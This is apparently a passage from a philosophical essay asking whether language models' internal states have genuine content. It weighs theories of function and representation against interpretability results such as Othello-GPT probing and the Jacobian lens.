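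Self-maintenance provides a modest standard, which a part can fail to meet and which doesn't depend on an investigator's choice. Training also provides a standard of this kind. Engineers chose the loss, but which outputs it reinforced is now a fact about the past. If a norm has to involve something that matters to the system, training doesn't provide one. But Bickhard allows a candle flame a standard of success, so he would need a reason to demand more of a network. Premise 3 therefore seems false for the modest kind of function that the argument needs.

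It is less clear what a network's states represent on Shea's theory. Suppose that a mountain is 4,300 metres high, but most of the training texts say 4,100, and a state of the model leads it to write "4,100". The state is accurate if it represents what the texts say, but false if it represents the mountain's height. Writing "4,100" lowered the loss in training because it agreed with most of the texts, so a critic could accept that the network has content but deny that any of it is about mountains.

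*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, bases the standard on present use instead of training. A system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F, even if nobody knows that the component exists. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that could withstand seawater. Minerals they knew nothing about made it durable by forming plate-like structures, so forming these structures was the minerals' function. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, the state behind "4,100" fails to make its contribution and so misrepresents the mountain. The proposal suits engineers, who mostly want to know why a model fails at its current job. But if a novelist used the same chatbot to imitate a mistaken guidebook,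 the state would no longer be in error, so its content depends on people's purposes and is not the network's own.

In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini say that tools have functions too. They defend a new version of the goal-contribution account, on which functions are regular contributions to organisms' goals. The goals they list are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Unlike earlier versions, theirs doesn't require the thing that contributes to a goal to be goal-directed itself. Contributions must be regular so that flukes don't count as functions. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office, headaches don't acquire the function of protecting people from bombs. A part malfunctions if it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation, so digestion that slows down during hard exercise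 is not malfunctioning.

Dong and Piccinini consider this mostly compatible with the organizational account, since maintaining oneself amounts to surviving and developing. On their view, a translation program that regularly helps travellers find a doctor could have a function without maintaining itself. This contradicts premise 3 as stated, but the goals the program serves belong to the travellers. An organizational theorist could revise the premise to say that a function requires a self-maintaining system that either has the part or benefits from it. Deployment functions also fit the revised premise, because people maintain themselves. Functions that a machine acquires by learning do not fit it if they can exist without benefiting anyone.

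### Content without functions

Some theories of content don't mention functions, and if one of them is right, premise 2 is false. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein survey the main theories and argue that language models meet a range of conditions drawn from them. One condition is that a state carries information about the world, and another is that a set of states shares the world's structure.

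In a weak sense, a state F carries information about a condition G if learning that F is present changes the probability of G, so that $P(G \mid F) \neq P(G)$. Dretske's stricter definition requires F to make G certain. Researchers look for information in a network by training a separate classifier, called a probe, to guess some fact from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while it processes an input.

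Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They gave it lists such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to give legal moves a high probability. They then used probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one wrong square per board. If the errors were independent, they would read the whole board correctly about a third of the time.

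As in the example of the cat and the small fox, information alone doesn't explain how a state can be false. If a pattern of activations usually occurs when a square is black but sometimes when it is white, something besides this correlation has to make it mean "black", and functions are the usual candidate.

Structural theories hold that states represent things when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a language model trained only on text, grids of 0s containing a single 1, with sample answers describing where the 1 was. After examples limited to north and east, it could also answer questions about south and west, and adapt when they rotated the grids. In a similar test, examples of reds helped it match names for blues with the numbers that specify them on a screen.

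Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure may not settle what a state represents, because different things can have the same structure. Twelve states arranged in a circle match the hours on a clock face and the months of the year equally well. They suggest combining structure with other conditions, but it is an open question whether those must include functions. Fodor tried to explain error without functions. His theory has problems, but they don't show that every such theory must fail, so Premise 2 is plausible but unproven.

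These theories also offer an answer to the objection that a network trained on text can represent only text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that things in the world cause people to write about them, and the writing then shapes the network. Even a direct causal chain may be unnecessary. A barometer can represent a coming storm that has no effect on it, because falling pressure causes both the reading and the storm. They also cite Shai and colleagues, who in 2024 trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to reflect how probable each hidden state was, as well as which symbol was likely to come next. A network can therefore track the hidden causes of the text it learns from. That still doesn't settle whether the state behind "4,100" is false, because the answer depends on whether that state tracks the texts or the mountain.

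Premise 1 is harder to reject, but it needs a qualification. If someone assumes for the sake of argument that Paris is in Spain, her assumption is false, but she has not failed at anything. So a state can have content without being supposed to be true. A defender can reply that people can make such assumptions only because they already have beliefs about Paris and Spain, and that those beliefs are supposed to be true. The argument would then need norms only for the states that others depend on, not for every state with content.

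### Editing a network's board

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. If Othello-GPT's activations recorded only the list of moves, a probe that had learned the rules could work out the board from that list. Researchers therefore change the activations to see whether the output changes as expected. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple" after the words "I ate these". If an activation seems to mark the plural, and switching it to its singular value makes "apple" more probable, the model was probably using it.

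Li and colleagues did this with the squares of the Othello board. When they edited the activations their probes had identified, the network's predictions changed accordingly and could even include moves that were illegal in the actual game. The probes had therefore found something the network uses to choose moves. Its method may be inelegant, since Lin and colleagues have suggested that it gets from board positions to moves through thousands of narrow rules.

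Lindsey and colleagues (2025) later traced the internal steps from input to output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. When the model wrote poetry, features for rhyming words became active before it wrote the lines ending in those words. A given concept activated the same core features in English, French and Chinese.

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that it identifies concepts that a model is poised to put into words. It does so by measuring the average causal effect of each activation on later outputs in many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If $h$ stands for the activations at one point in the network and $y$ for the scores of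 words it might produce later, the idea is roughly to calculate

$$\bar{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many contexts. Each entry gives the typical effect of a small increase in one activation on the score of one word.

A hypothetical example shows why the average is useful. Suppose that slightly increasing one activation in three texts changes the score of "rabbit" by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, while increasing another changes it by 2.4, −1.1 and −1.3. The second activation has the largest effect in any single text, but its average effect is zero. The first has an average effect of 0.8 and is the only one consistently connected with producing the word.

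*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the finding as a "reportable subframe" in a band of the model's intermediate layers. The comparison draws on a theory about which brain processes people have conscious access to. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe, control and reason with some of their brain processes, while others, such as adjusting their posture, are automatic. But Shea's simpler states can have content without being conscious, so evidence of content in a model would not show that the model was conscious.

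The lens classifies activations by the words they promote, so it is weaker evidence of content about the world than the Othello experiment. An activation that promotes "rabbit" could be about rabbits or only about the word. In Othello, changing one square can change whether several moves are legal. If editing the activations as if one square had changed shifts the network's predictions to match, that is better evidence that the activations track the board.

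### Content or causal role

An organizational theorist can accept these results but deny that they reveal content. An intervention shows a state's causal role in the network. Moving a pin on the cylinder of a music box changes the tune predictably, but the pin isn't true or false. An exact twin of Othello-GPT that came about by chance would pass every test that the original passes. Shea thinks content depends on history, so these tests cannot establish it on his theory either.

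The theorist is right about this, but Othello-GPT comes closer to representing something than the music box does. When the edited network predicts an illegal move, a natural explanation is that it has the board wrong. The network also has much of what Bickhard requires. The probes show that its activations are in what he calls contact with the board, and the interventions show that these activations influence which moves it predicts. A legal move is a possible interaction in a fairly literal sense. But Bickhard's theory also requires that a system need to choose among its possible interactions in order to survive, and the network has no such need.

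Suppose engineers used Othello-GPT in a robot that had to play legal moves to obtain electricity and the spare parts it used to repair itself. An interactivist would presumably have to say that the network's states could now represent the board, even if they produced moves exactly as before. Bickhard complained that functions based on history make no difference to what a part does, and a similar complaint could be made here. He can answer that self-maintenance does make a difference, because the robot will break down if it plays badly. But that difference comes after a bad move, and the supposed representation of the board was meant to explain why the network made the move. Shea's appeal to history doesn't change how the state produces a move either, though it does help to explain why the network has such a state.

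### What the denial would mean for users

Even if the five-step argument were sound, language models could be just as useful. A tide table, for example, means something only to people who can read it, but sailors can still rely on it.

Engineers can also measure reliability without a theory of content, by counting how often a model's answers are correct. They still have reason to study the model's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Vafa and colleagues found models that did well on existing tests although their internal models of a task varied in coherence. Such a model might give good directions until a street closed. Models may also handle "A is B" but fail with "B is A". These are practical weaknesses whether the internal states represent anything or only play a causal role. If a certain activation usually precedes false answers, engineers can use it as a warning sign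 even if it has no content.

A model's sentences would still have meaning for readers, because the meanings of English words depend on how people use them. If a model writes that the maximum daily dose of a medicine is 20 tablets when it is 2, the sentence is false, and a patient who believes it is in danger. The argument would rule out saying that the model literally believed the wrong dose, or that it lied, since lying requires representing what one says as false. The company that offered the model as a source of medical advice could still be responsible for the error, as a publisher could be for a misprint in a table of doses.
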